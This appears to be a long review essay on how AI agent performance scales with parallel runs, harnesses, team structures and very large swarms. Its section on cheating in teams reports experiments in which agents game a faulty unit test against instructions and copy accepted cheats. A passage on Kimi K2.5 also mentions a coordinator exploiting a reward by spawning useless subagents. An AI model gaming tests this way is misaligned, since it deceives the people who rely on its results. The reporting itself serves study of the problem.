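The best submission from three separate agents was better than the best from one agent, though the confidence intervals overlap. Most of this gain disappeared when the system had to choose a submission. Agents that could message one another chose much worse submissions, even though their best ones were about as good as a single agent's. Small effects would be easy to miss with only 14 competitions, but the drop in medal rate from 55.7% to 33.3% is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

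Elaborate harnesses seem to help weaker models more. Brilliantov and colleagues found no published harness that significantly outperformed their single agent across the stronger models they tested. With GLM 5.2, the single agent won medals in 62.5% of 30 competitions and the best published harness in 47.1%. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, a harness called MLEvolve did slightly better than the single agent. The largest improvement in the study came from letting the model run code and read files itself, instead of having a program pass its text back and forth.

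Tam and colleagues found a similar trend when they changed how an agent remembers its earlier attempts. Keeping a short summary of every attempt, which the agent could expand when needed, raised scores on ten Kaggle competitions by 7.9% for gpt-oss-120b, 4.2% for GPT-6 Luna and 1.6% for GPT-6 Sol. But GPT-6 Sol, the strongest model, already scored 93 on a scale where 100 is the gold-medal threshold, so it had little room to improve. On a second benchmark, which measures how fast the agent can make programs run on a GPU, the same change raised scores by 19.2% for GPT-6 Luna and 8.3% for GPT-6 Sol. Results on a benchmark that models have nearly solved may therefore understate the value of a harness.

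Agents can also improve the harness themselves. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one agent rewrote the code of another for eight days and kept each change that raised the second agent's score at a fixed budget. It kept seven of the 99 proposed changes, including a new search method and better ways of managing memory. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a harness that the company's engineers had developed over two years. The second agent ran Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively cheap model, so this fits the pattern that weaker models benefit more from a good harness.

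### How much results vary from run to run

Small differences between these systems' scores mean little because the same agent's score can vary noticeably between runs. Chan and colleagues report a standard error of 1.1 points from 16 runs of o1-preview over all 75 competitions. This implies a standard deviation of about 4.4 points for a single run, so two runs of the same agent would typically differ by about 5 points. The instructions for *MLE-bench* recommend at least three runs for this reason. Even then, the difference between two three-run averages would have a standard error of about 3.6 points. Brilliantov and colleagues note that published studies seldom use more than three runs and that a new system's reported advantage can be smaller than the variation between runs.

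Averaging over dozens of competitions also hides most of the variation between runs on each one. ResearchGym reports tasks separately, and on several of them the standard deviation between runs was about as large as the mean. Searches over harness designs also vary between runs. Srikanth and colleagues' eight-day procedure kept seven changes in the first run, two in one repeat and four in the other.

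Repeated runs may add less when an agent improves, because a better agent can also be more consistent. Srikanth and colleagues tested their agents on improving a physics-based weather model, a kind of task that was not used in the search for a better harness. Two improved versions of the agent found the same family of changes in all three of their runs and made nearly identical gains. The original version found a comparable solution in at most one run out of three. The improved versions therefore needed only one run to find such a solution, while the original would be more likely to find it if run several times.

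## Many short attempts compared with one long one

A budget of a million tokens allows one long run or a hundred separate attempts of 10,000 tokens each. The better choice depends on how much the later steps of a long run benefit from the earlier ones, and on how long an agent can work before its accumulated history makes it perform worse.

### What a long run gains and how it fails

Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. An agent that can tell when a step has failed, for example by running a test, can retry only that step. On average it needs two tries per step, or 20 in all. If it had to go back to the first step after every failure, it would need 2,046 tries on average.

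This advantage disappears if the agent can't tell that a step has failed. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right but never catches a mistake has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and less than a 1% chance of completing 500. An agent may also commit to a bad approach early. If it picks a workable approach 30% of the time and never reconsiders, extra time can't raise its success rate above 30%. Four fresh attempts would include at least one with a workable approach 76% of the time.

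Long runs also fill up the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can read at once, which is a million for GPT-5.6 Sol. When an agent's history no longer fits, the software can replace the older parts with a summary. Developers call this compaction, and the agent loses any detail the summary leaves out.

Tokens late in a long run also take more computation, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, a process called attention. One run of 100,000 tokens involves about 5 billion such comparisons, while ten runs of 10,000 tokens involve about 0.5 billion. Attention is only part of the computation, so the total differs by less than a factor of ten, but counting tokens still understates how much computation long runs take relative to short ones.

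Parallel work also has a limit, because some steps have to wait for others. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates tasks as networks of steps, where a step can start only after all the steps it builds on are finished. A coordinator assigns a new agent to a waiting step whenever an existing agent runs out of steps that are ready. Suppose a task contains 100 hours of work and its longest chain of dependent steps takes 20 hours. Four agents need at least 25 hours, and five or more need at least 20.

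### Revising an answer or starting again

The first careful comparisons used single questions rather than long tasks. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell and colleagues fixed the amount of computation a model could use and varied how it was split between revising earlier answers and making fresh attempts. The best split depended on the question's difficulty, and harder questions needed a particular mix. Choosing the split by difficulty could beat best-of-k with as little as a quarter of the computation, even when the researchers had to predict the difficulty. A mix makes sense if revision can repair an answer that is nearly right, while a fresh attempt may find a different approach.

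Early reasoning models gained less from revision. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) compared 40 successive revisions of an answer with ten separate solutions, using QwQ and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For the same number of tokens, separate solutions raised coverage much more.

The comparison was closer for the answer that a user would get. A majority vote needs at least three attempts, so a second one adds nothing, whereas revision helped the distilled model until it had used about 10,000 tokens, but not beyond that. However, the models were only rereading their own work, without the outside feedback that makes retrying a failed step worthwhile.

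### When longer runs stopped helping general agents

Agents with tools do get such feedback. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, from Carnegie Mellon University, tested them on 496 tasks: 189 web searches, 130 coding and command-line tasks, 102 other tool-using tasks, such as customer service, and 75 calculations from long documents. The agents had to choose from the same 301 tools for every task. The study tested ten models, then used five of them to examine longer and repeated runs: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-Next. All five date from 2025, and they don't include the two highest scorers, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

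To lengthen the runs, the team set a budget for the total context and made the agent use all of it. Whenever an agent tried to finish early, the team told it to continue. They started a fresh run for each budget. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, as a simple average across the five models.

| Tasks | 64,000 tokens | 80,000 | 96,000 | 112,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 14.3 | 17.8 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 19.3 |
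| Coding | 13.9 | 16.2 | 19.5 | 17.5 | 15.3 |
| Other tools | 45.3 | 41.3 | 42.4 | 39.1 | 36.5 |

Longer runs stopped helping at about 112,000 tokens on search and 96,000 on coding, and they made results worse from the start on tasks with other tools. Calculations based on documents needed larger budgets. Their average score rose from 36.0% at 128,000 tokens to 40.5% at 160,000, then fell to 39.5% at 192,000.

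Individual models responded very differently to larger budgets. On search, Qwen3-235B improved from 5.1% to 20.1% at 112,000 tokens and then fell back to 18.1%, while DeepSeek-R1 did best with the smallest budget. The same task often went from solved to unsolved and back as the budget grew. The researchers think agents sometimes lost a correct early answer as their history grew, but some of these changes are due to chance, because every run started afresh.

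The experiment exaggerates both the rise and the fall. The tool descriptions alone took up 42,000 tokens by one of the paper's counts and nearly 64,000 by another, so the smallest budget probably left little room for work. The experiment also made agents keep going after they had the right answer, so they could lose it, whereas in normal use they would stop.

Neither progress summaries nor feedback from GPT-5 removed the decline. On coding, Qwen3-235B fell from 27.7% at 96,000 tokens to 18.4% at 144,000. When it summarised its progress before each turn, it fell from 24.1% to 17.8%. Feedback from GPT-5 raised the scores, but they still fell from 28.0% to 23.1%. The team left out methods that compress the context, because these shrink it instead of using more computation. The results therefore don't show whether an agent that compresses its context would stall in the same way.

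For the parallel runs, the team ran up to four separate attempts at each task. The next table again shows results averaged over the five models. The last column gives the results when each model compared its own attempts in pairs and returned the winner.

| Tasks | One attempt | Coverage with four | Attempt chosen from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 19.1% | 29.7% | 24.2% |
| Coding | 16.8% | 30.0% | 25.2% |
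| Calculations from documents | 38.0% | 58.7% | 42.7% |
| Other tools | 52.3% | 66.4% | 52.2% |

Comparing attempts in pairs recovered about two-thirds of the possible gain on coding, half on search, a quarter on the calculations and none on the tasks with other tools. This was the team's fairest measure of selection. When a model judged its attempts one at a time, the score was based on how many of the correct attempts it accepted and ignored any wrong ones it would have accepted. The "majority vote" on coding counted how many attempts passed the benchmark's tests, which a user wouldn't have. In another test, of two models with up to 16 attempts, coverage kept rising but the gap between coverage and selection remained.

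These experiments don't settle whether parallel or serial work is better, because the team did not give the two equal compute. They do suggest that agents from 2025 couldn't use extra tokens to improve their answers much, in parallel or in series, without an external check on their work.

### Ord's estimate of what a swarm is worth

The philosopher Toby Ord compared single agents with swarms, in which agents work together instead of making separate attempts. This account follows the newsletter *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), which quotes and summarises his post *Swarm Scaling*. A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each agent in the swarm therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so in theory the swarm could finish in about half the time.

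Clark doesn't name the data behind these figures. OpenAI's release notes for GPT-5.6, which Tabbit reproduces, describe a similar comparison between a single agent and "ultra", a setting that runs four agents in parallel. The comparison covers BrowseComp, SEC-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.1, with a 16-agent version added on the first two. GPT-5.6 also has a serial option, "max", which gives the model more time to reason and revise.

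Ord's figures give an estimate of λ, where N parallel workers are worth one worker given N^λ times the effort. Let T be the number of tokens that the single agent used. Each agent in the swarm used T/2, and together the four matched the single agent, so

4^λ × T/2 = T, which gives 4^λ = 2 and λ = 0.5

Ord also estimates that using ten times as many agents helps only as much as giving one agent 3 to 5 times as many tokens. If 10^λ is between 3 and 5, λ is between about 0.48 and 0.70, so the four-agent result is near the bottom of Ord's range.

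To match one agent, a swarm of N takes 1/N^λ of the time and uses N^(1−λ) times as many tokens.

| Agents | Times faster if λ = 0.5 | Times the tokens if λ = 0.5 | Times faster if λ = 0.7 | Times the tokens if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 32 | 126 | 8 |

The last two rows are speculative because they assume that λ stays the same as the swarm grows. The 100-hour example shows that this assumption eventually fails on a task with a long chain of dependent steps.

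When λ is below 1, one agent working for longer is cheaper than a swarm. Ord concludes that the main reason to use a swarm is speed. Clark is more optimistic and expects higher returns as developers learn to coordinate agents well. Ord had hoped for a lower λ, because that would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

The value of λ also depends on how well the single agent uses its extra time. On Wang and colleagues' machine learning task, two separate 6-hour attempts beat one 12-hour run, so doubling the number of agents helped more than doubling the time, and λ was above 1.

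Hambardzumyan and colleagues' Kaggle experiments imply values between these. Four GPUs that shared a population of solutions for 24 hours scored 71.2, compared with 63.5 for one GPU over 72 hours, so 4^λ was more than 3 and λ was above 0.79. Eight GPUs running plain restarts for 24 hours scored 64.0, about the same as one GPU over 72 hours, so 8^λ was about 3 and λ was about 0.53. These figures are rough because the scores are noisy, but they suggest that sharing results can raise λ considerably.

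### Beyond the context window

Ord acknowledges that curves of this kind usually stop before the limits of current context windows. A single agent that goes past a million tokens has to compact its history, and Ord guesses that its performance would then rise a little more slowly. After many millions of tokens and repeated compaction, adding agents could become competitive with running one agent for longer.

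A swarm only partly avoids the problem. Ten agents with 900,000 tokens each could stay within their context windows, but none could read everything the others had written, so they would have to exchange summaries, which also lose detail. Ord tentatively suggests that the measured results for swarms already include this loss, while those for single agents don't yet include the loss from compaction. If so, a λ measured on shorter tasks is too low for very long ones.

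### When parallel work is worth its price

For shorter tasks, the choice depends on what a delay costs. Suppose one agent would take H hours and use C dollars' worth of tokens, and each hour of waiting costs v dollars. A swarm of N that does equally well costs C·N^(1−λ) in tokens and vH/N^λ in waiting. The total is lowest when

N = λvH / ((1 − λ)C)

With λ = 0.5, the best number of agents is the cost of waiting for one agent divided by the cost of its tokens. If one agent would take 8 hours and use $40 of tokens, and each hour of delay costs $100, the best number is 20. The 20 agents would finish in 1.8 hours, and the total cost, including delay, would fall from $840 to about $360. If an hour's delay costs $5 or less, one agent is best.

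Parallel work can also be worthwhile when there is no hurry, if a single agent has stopped improving or its history no longer fits in its context window. Separate attempts then help only if a verifier can pick out the good ones. In the Carnegie Mellon study, the agents had no such verifier for the tasks with other tools, and four attempts did no better than one.

Both reasons can apply at once, as in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, where about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours. If λ were still between 0.5 and 0.7 with that many agents, which is a very long extrapolation, one agent would have needed 100 to 630 times as long, or one to six years. It would also have written more than a billion tokens, over a thousand times what fits in a million-token context window.

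## Teams of agents that divide work and communicate

How much a team gains over a single agent depends on how its members divide the work and what they tell one another. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study from Google and MIT, compared four common structures:

- Independent agents work in parallel without communicating, and the system joins their results at the end.
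- In a centralised team, a coordinator (or orchestrator) gives tasks to the other agents, which report only to it.
- In a decentralised, or peer-to-peer, team, every agent can message every other agent, and they settle on an answer over several rounds of discussion.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets the other agents exchange some messages directly.

A coordinator with ten workers has ten channels to manage, whereas ten peers that all communicate with each other have 45. But in a centralised team all communication passes through the coordinator, which has to read every report and can delay the workers.

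### One question through a coordinator

Claude Research is a centralised team. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives the example of finding all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A lead agent plans the search and saves the plan to memory in case its context window fills up. It then splits the task into parts, such as groups of companies, and gives each part to a subagent.

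Each subagent searches in its own context window and returns only a condensed version of its findings, according to the passages that Willison quotes. The text one subagent reads about its companies therefore takes up no space in the others' windows. The lead agent merges the findings into an answer. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* also describes a citation agent in Claude Research that handles the sources. Checking sources can expose an unsupported claim, but it can't reveal that a subagent missed a board member.

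The team found the right answers, while a single agent that searched step by step failed. In Claude Research, Claude Opus 4 led the team and the subagents ran the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4, so a stronger model does not explain the system's large advantage over a single Opus 4. The extra tokens probably mattered more, since Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp. According to Epoch AI, Claude Research uses about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

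Coordinators can also divide work badly. Early versions of Anthropic's system started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. Anthropic now tells the lead agent in its prompt how many to start.

### Teams on a fixed budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra computation. They gave every structure the same tools and prompts and limited total steps, so each team member had fewer steps than an agent working alone. The first version of the study, which Kim and Liu (2026) summarise in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, covered 180 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. The revised version covers 260, with up to nine models on each of six benchmarks. The newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the revised version's average scores, in per cent.

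| Benchmark | One agent | Independent agents | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 57 | 17 | 28 |

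Peer-to-peer teams scored only 3 to 4 points higher than a single agent on web research and office tasks. On PlanCraft, every team structure did much worse than a single agent. Averaged over all benchmarks and structures, teams scored 0.3% lower than single agents.

Teams did well on financial analysis because it divides easily. When a team assesses a merger, for example, one agent can study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third the effects on its operations. PlanCraft tasks are mostly short chains of steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite into place and crafts the wall. A coordinated team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, though only the third agent's work was necessary. The agents' messages to each other used up budget they needed for the task.

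The budgets may have been too small for a fair test of teamwork. Runs averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens, which leaves 1,200 for each member of a team of four. The researchers also don't seem to have matched token use as closely as they intended. Coordinated teams succeeded about as often as single agents overall, but had only a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which would be impossible if both had used the same number of tokens. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, each model attempted only 20 tasks, so differences of a few points there could easily be due to chance.

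The system joined the independent agents' outputs without voting on them or checking which was right, so these agents' poor scores are not evidence against best-of-k.

Kim, Gu and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the results. In this model, the benefit of adding agents shrinks as a single agent's accuracy rises, and it disappears at about 45%. Above this threshold, the overhead of coordination outweighs what the team can gain. The rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of language model and benchmark in tests on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

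The threshold is only a rough guide. Peer-to-peer teams gained on Workbench even though one agent already scored 63%, and coordinated teams lost on Terminal-Bench even though one agent scored only 34%. The relationship behind the threshold also lost statistical significance once the researchers allowed for similarities between results on the same benchmark. If the threshold is right, better models will need teams only for harder tasks.

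The study also estimates that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and coordinated teams 4.4 times. The researchers calculated these figures from the tokens in the agents' records, as a measure of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents (on 63% of tasks, compared with 53%), and coordinated teams failed on 54%. In the statistical model, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on scores.

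A coordinator seems to prevent some mistakes. Agents with a coordinator overlooked facts established earlier at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 24.1% for independent agents.

The statistical model explains 37% of the variation in scores among combinations left out of the fitting, down from 51% in the first version. It picks the best of the five structures (the four teams or a single agent) 87% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. But the combinations it was tested on came from benchmarks also used to fit it, and predicting scores on a new benchmark was much harder. A simpler model that used only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36% of the variation, so measuring how the agents coordinated added very little.

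### How large a team should be

Larger teams spend more of their effort on communication. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that total turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7, so doubling a team more than tripled its turns. They concluded that with a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four leave each agent too little for its own reasoning. But in a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Peer-to-peer teams running the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer agents.

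Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had one to eight copies of a model discuss exam questions. The agents took turns for three rounds, each reading all earlier messages before writing its own, and the first agent then wrote the final answer. Token use grew as the square of the number of agents, because n agents write 3n messages and the full discussion so far is reread before each one. This gives a total of 3n(3n − 1)/2 message readings, which is 15 for two agents and 276 for eight.

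For models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, accuracy generally rose and then fell as the team grew. On abstract algebra, teams running Qwen2.5-72B scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. In this test, Li, Gu and colleagues added filler text to keep the total length the same for every team, so longer contexts alone can't explain the fall. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters got worse with more agents.

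This is weak evidence for a general law. Each subject had 17 questions, which the teams answered three times, so the rise from 61% to 73% is six more right answers out of 51. Li, Gu and colleagues also claim an inverted U only for models whose teams do at least as well as a single agent at two or more team sizes, which excludes the cases where adding agents only hurt.

In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave agents different jobs on 89 command-line tasks. In the team of three, one agent solved the task, another tested the solution and a third summarised the result. The team of five added an agent to explore the system first and another to approve the work. The team of seven also gave planning to a separate agent and added another to refine the solution. Agents passed on only short summaries of their work, so costs grew roughly in proportion to team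 size rather than to its square.

| Agents | Tasks solved, GPT-5-mini | Tasks solved, GPT-5-nano | Output tokens compared with one agent (GPT-5-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 9.7% | 1 |
| 3 | 34.1% | 9.0% | 2.0 times |
| 5 | 34.8% | 10.5% | 2.4 times |
| 7 | 31.5% | 10.5% | 4.2 times |

GPT-5-mini scored highest with five agents, though less than a point higher than with three. Its score fell with seven agents largely because of the benchmark's time limits. The team of seven ran out of time on an average of 50 tasks per run, compared with about three for a single agent, so the best team size might have been different with longer limits. The weaker GPT-5-nano gained almost nothing from working in a team of any size.

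Separate attempts look better than any of these teams if a reliable verifier is available. In three runs, the single GPT-5-mini agent solved 38 of the 89 tasks (43%) at least once. Three runs use about three times as many tokens as one run, more than the team of five used but fewer than the team of seven.

Qian and colleagues introduced MacNet in 2024 and used it to connect more than a thousand agents. Li, Gu and colleagues describe it as a network in which work flows in one direction and agents receive only local information. Performance followed a logistic curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, and finally leveling off. Unlike the inverted U in the two smaller studies, this curve never falls.

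The way the agents communicate could explain the difference. If each agent reads a fixed number of messages, the total reading grows in proportion to the number of agents, but if every agent reads every message, it grows with the square of that number. Limiting what each agent reads makes a team of a thousand possible but not necessarily worthwhile, since agents added after performance levels off use more computation and improve the result very little. Kim, Gu and colleagues also cite later work that found no universal pattern in how performance grows with the number of agents.

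### What training to cooperate changes

The team-size experiments by Li, Gu and colleagues and by Sander and colleagues may understate what teams can do, because the researchers chose the teams' structure and assigned roles to models they had not trained to work in those teams. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that developers would replace hand-written roles with models that learn from experience when to start other agents and how to divide the work, just as training had replaced prompts that told models to think step by step.

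Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can run up to 100 subagents. Moonshot reports that it trained the coordinating agent with reinforcement learning while keeping the subagents' model fixed. The coordinator often reverted to using a single agent for everything, which the developers call serial collapse. To prevent this, they added a reward for starting subagents. Because the coordinator could exploit that reward by starting many useless ones, they also rewarded it for the share of subtasks that the subagents finished. They gradually reduced both extra rewards to zero, leaving only the reward for doing the task well.

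The developers also measured the length of a run in a way that favours useful parallel work. At each stage, they counted the coordinator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the coordinator takes 2 steps and three subagents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 32 steps instead of 54. Adding a fourth subagent lowers this count only if it takes over some of the 30-step job.

On searches that cover many items, the swarm needed 3 to 4.5 times fewer of these steps than a single agent to reach the same performance. The largest saving implies a parallelism exponent λ of about 0.33 if the swarm used all 100 subagents, or 0.65 if it used ten. Running more agents at once doesn't guarantee a larger saving. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once of the models tested, but its time saving was no larger than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

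These comparisons are with a single agent, but a trained team should also beat the same number of agents working separately. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) tested this with small models in *s³*. They trained teams of four with a shared reward and no assigned roles, and trained single agents with the same number of runs and the same token limit per agent. In one task, the agents searched separate copies of a branching maze, and the team succeeded if any agent found the exit. Agents could message each other about which branches they were taking or had finished.

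Six communicating agents succeeded about 7 percentage points more often than six separate ones, and four communicating agents nearly matched six separate ones. Communication almost halved the overlap between the rooms the agents explored. With larger numbers of agents, separate agents also succeeded almost 100% of the time, so communication could add little.

In the other task, each agent held one number and at least one agent had to submit the whole list in order, so agents could not solve it without communicating. Trained teams of four succeeded 93% of the time. When Jha and colleagues instead rewarded each agent only for its own answer, teams succeeded 13% of the time, because agents learned to read their teammates' numbers without sending their own.

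Even the teams with a shared reward struggled when they grew to sixteen agents. An agent that needs a number from every teammate must receive and record each one correctly. If each transfer succeeds 97% of the time, all three transfers succeed 91% of the time in a team of four, but all fifteen succeed only 63% of the time in a team of sixteen. Adding agents therefore makes it easier to search for something that any one of them could find, but harder to combine information spread among all of them.

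The objection that hand-built teams understate what training can do is therefore partly right. Training can reduce repeated work and improve what agents share. It might also prevent losses like those on PlanCraft by teaching a coordinator to leave short tasks to one agent. But it can't shorten a chain of steps that have to happen in order. The evidence so far comes from searches that divide easily and from two simple tasks with models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, and Jha and colleagues trained each version only once, so another run might give different results.

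### How cheating spreads through a team

Agents that build on one another's work can copy bad solutions as well as good ones. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, most running GPT-5.6-Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report that the test was faulty.

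Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Agents in teams shared a record of the code each member had submitted and whether it had passed the automatic tests. Of the agents who saw a cheat that had passed, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Even with no example to copy, 33% of team members cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The main cause was a sentence in the instructions explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and no such sentence.

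A larger team is more likely to include an agent that cheats. If each agent independently cheats 7% of the time, at least one member cheats in 25% of teams of four and 69% of teams of sixteen. A cheat affects only one result when agents work separately, but it can affect nearly all later results when they share a record. The verifier's false positive rate is then no longer fixed, because other agents can learn from one accepted wrong answer how to get more accepted.

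Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. A reviewer model rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because they treat an "accepted" label as permission and because the code shows them a method that passes. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so the label matters. The method must matter too, because many agents copied cheats labelled as rejected.

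Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record was unlabeled, compared with 82% when it was labeled "accepted".

Vaid also placed a single cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% after three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so whether cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

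The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also depends on the model. One such cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may not behave this way, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, because no honest solution could pass all the tests and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. For agents that share results, Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then.

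## What runs with hundreds to ten thousand agents have produced

Most controlled experiments on teams of agents have used fewer than 30. In 2026, companies and universities put hundreds or thousands of agents to work on a large program, a famous problem in mathematics, a biological dataset and hundreds of small research studies. They were more interested in getting results than in measuring the effect of team size, so they seldom tried the same job with fewer agents.

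| Run | Agents | Time | Check on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the SQLite database program | Hundreds at once | 4 hours to the main comparison | Tests hidden from the agents |
| Navier–Stokes problem | About 10,000 at once | 88 hours, then 17 for the formal proof | Lean |
| Disrupted genes in mouse brains | 1,946 | 32 minutes | Experts compared reports |
| Community of 35 laboratories | 936 | Twelve weeks | Agents reran code and reviewed papers |

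### Rebuilding a database from its manual

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a swarm of agents build a web browser from scratch. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes the browser as a successful proof of concept that fell far short of polished software. Cursor then redesigned the swarm and ran the old and new versions on another project, rebuilding SQLite in the programming language Rust. The agents worked from SQLite's 835-page manual, without its source code, its tests, a working copy or internet access.

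Planner agents split the goal into smaller and smaller pieces but never write code, so their context windows don't fill up with detail. Worker agents write the code for each piece without doing any planning, which leaves each one its whole window for one narrow job. Lin suspects that the swarm can grow mainly because of this division of labor, and less because its agents work in parallel. If so, having workers handle the same pieces one after another would keep much of the benefit, though the project would take far longer.

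Cursor graded the programs on a suite of millions of database queries with known answers. The agents didn't know the suite existed, so they couldn't write code to fit it. Cursor's staff also checked the code for cheating afterwards.

Cursor tried four combinations of models. After four hours, the new swarm had answered 73–85% of the queries correctly, depending on the models, and the old swarm had answered 11–77%. All four runs of the new swarm later reached 100%. The two swarms differed most when Grok 4.5 did both the planning and the coding.

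| Grok 4.5 as planner and worker | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Saved changes to the code in about two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Clashes between agents' changes | Over 70,000 in under two hours | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Clashes in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages in the program | 54 | 9 |

The old swarm was far busier, but Lin thinks most of its activity was wasted. In total, 1,173 agents edited its most contested file. Planners unaware of one another built the same component more than once, and the program ended up with three separate packages for SQL, the database query language. Cursor paused this run before it reached two hours.

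Some of the old swarms did succeed, but their programs were much longer. When Anthropic's Fable 5 did the planning, both the old and new swarms eventually passed the full test suite. The old swarm's database engine had 64,305 lines of code, compared with 9,908 for the new swarm's.

Cursor had changed many things between the two versions. In the new one, planners must settle design questions themselves, avoid giving the same question to two branches of the project, and record their decisions in shared documents. When two agents' changes clash, a neutral third agent resolves the conflict. Workers can flag a file that is too large for another agent to split up. Agents also keep a short shared guide to anything unexpected they find, which every new agent reads when it starts.

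Cursor also varied the reviewing agents. Some read a worker's full record, some only its output and some only the code, and some ran on different models. No single kind of reviewer caught everything. Lin suspects that combining reviewers that make different mistakes did much to keep the quality up. But Cursor introduced all the changes together, so the comparison can't show which ones mattered.

Both versions used the same models and had the same amount of time, so this is good evidence that coordination can matter more than the amount of activity. It is weaker evidence about the size of the improvement, because Cursor chose a task that the old swarm had struggled with and Lin reports only one run for each combination. SQLite's source code is also public, so the models may have learned parts of it in training, which would make the task easier than writing a new kind of program.

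The cost of a run depended heavily on which model did which job. A run with GPT-5.5 in both roles cost $10,565, while one with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339. Most of the difference came from the workers, which used at least 69% of the tokens in every run. The GPT-5.5 workers cost $9,373 and the Composer workers $411. The planner also affected how much the workers cost. Fable 5 used so few tokens as planner that it cost slightly less than Opus 4.8, even though its price per token was about twice as high. But its workers used several times as many tokens as those under Opus, and the whole run was substantially more expensive.

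None of these results comes from a single agent. Lin mentions running Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own", which seems to mean that one model filled both roles in the swarm. Cursor graded those runs only informally. The experiment also didn't test Lin's expectation that a single agent would drift on a project of this size because it has to keep both the overall goal and the current detail in its context.

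### How 10,000 agents reached the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's agents proved that a breakdown can happen. In their example, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks.

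OpenAI began on September 1, 2026 by assigning groups of agents to every Millennium problem then open and a few other problems. It asked some of the Navier–Stokes groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Agents could exchange messages within their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

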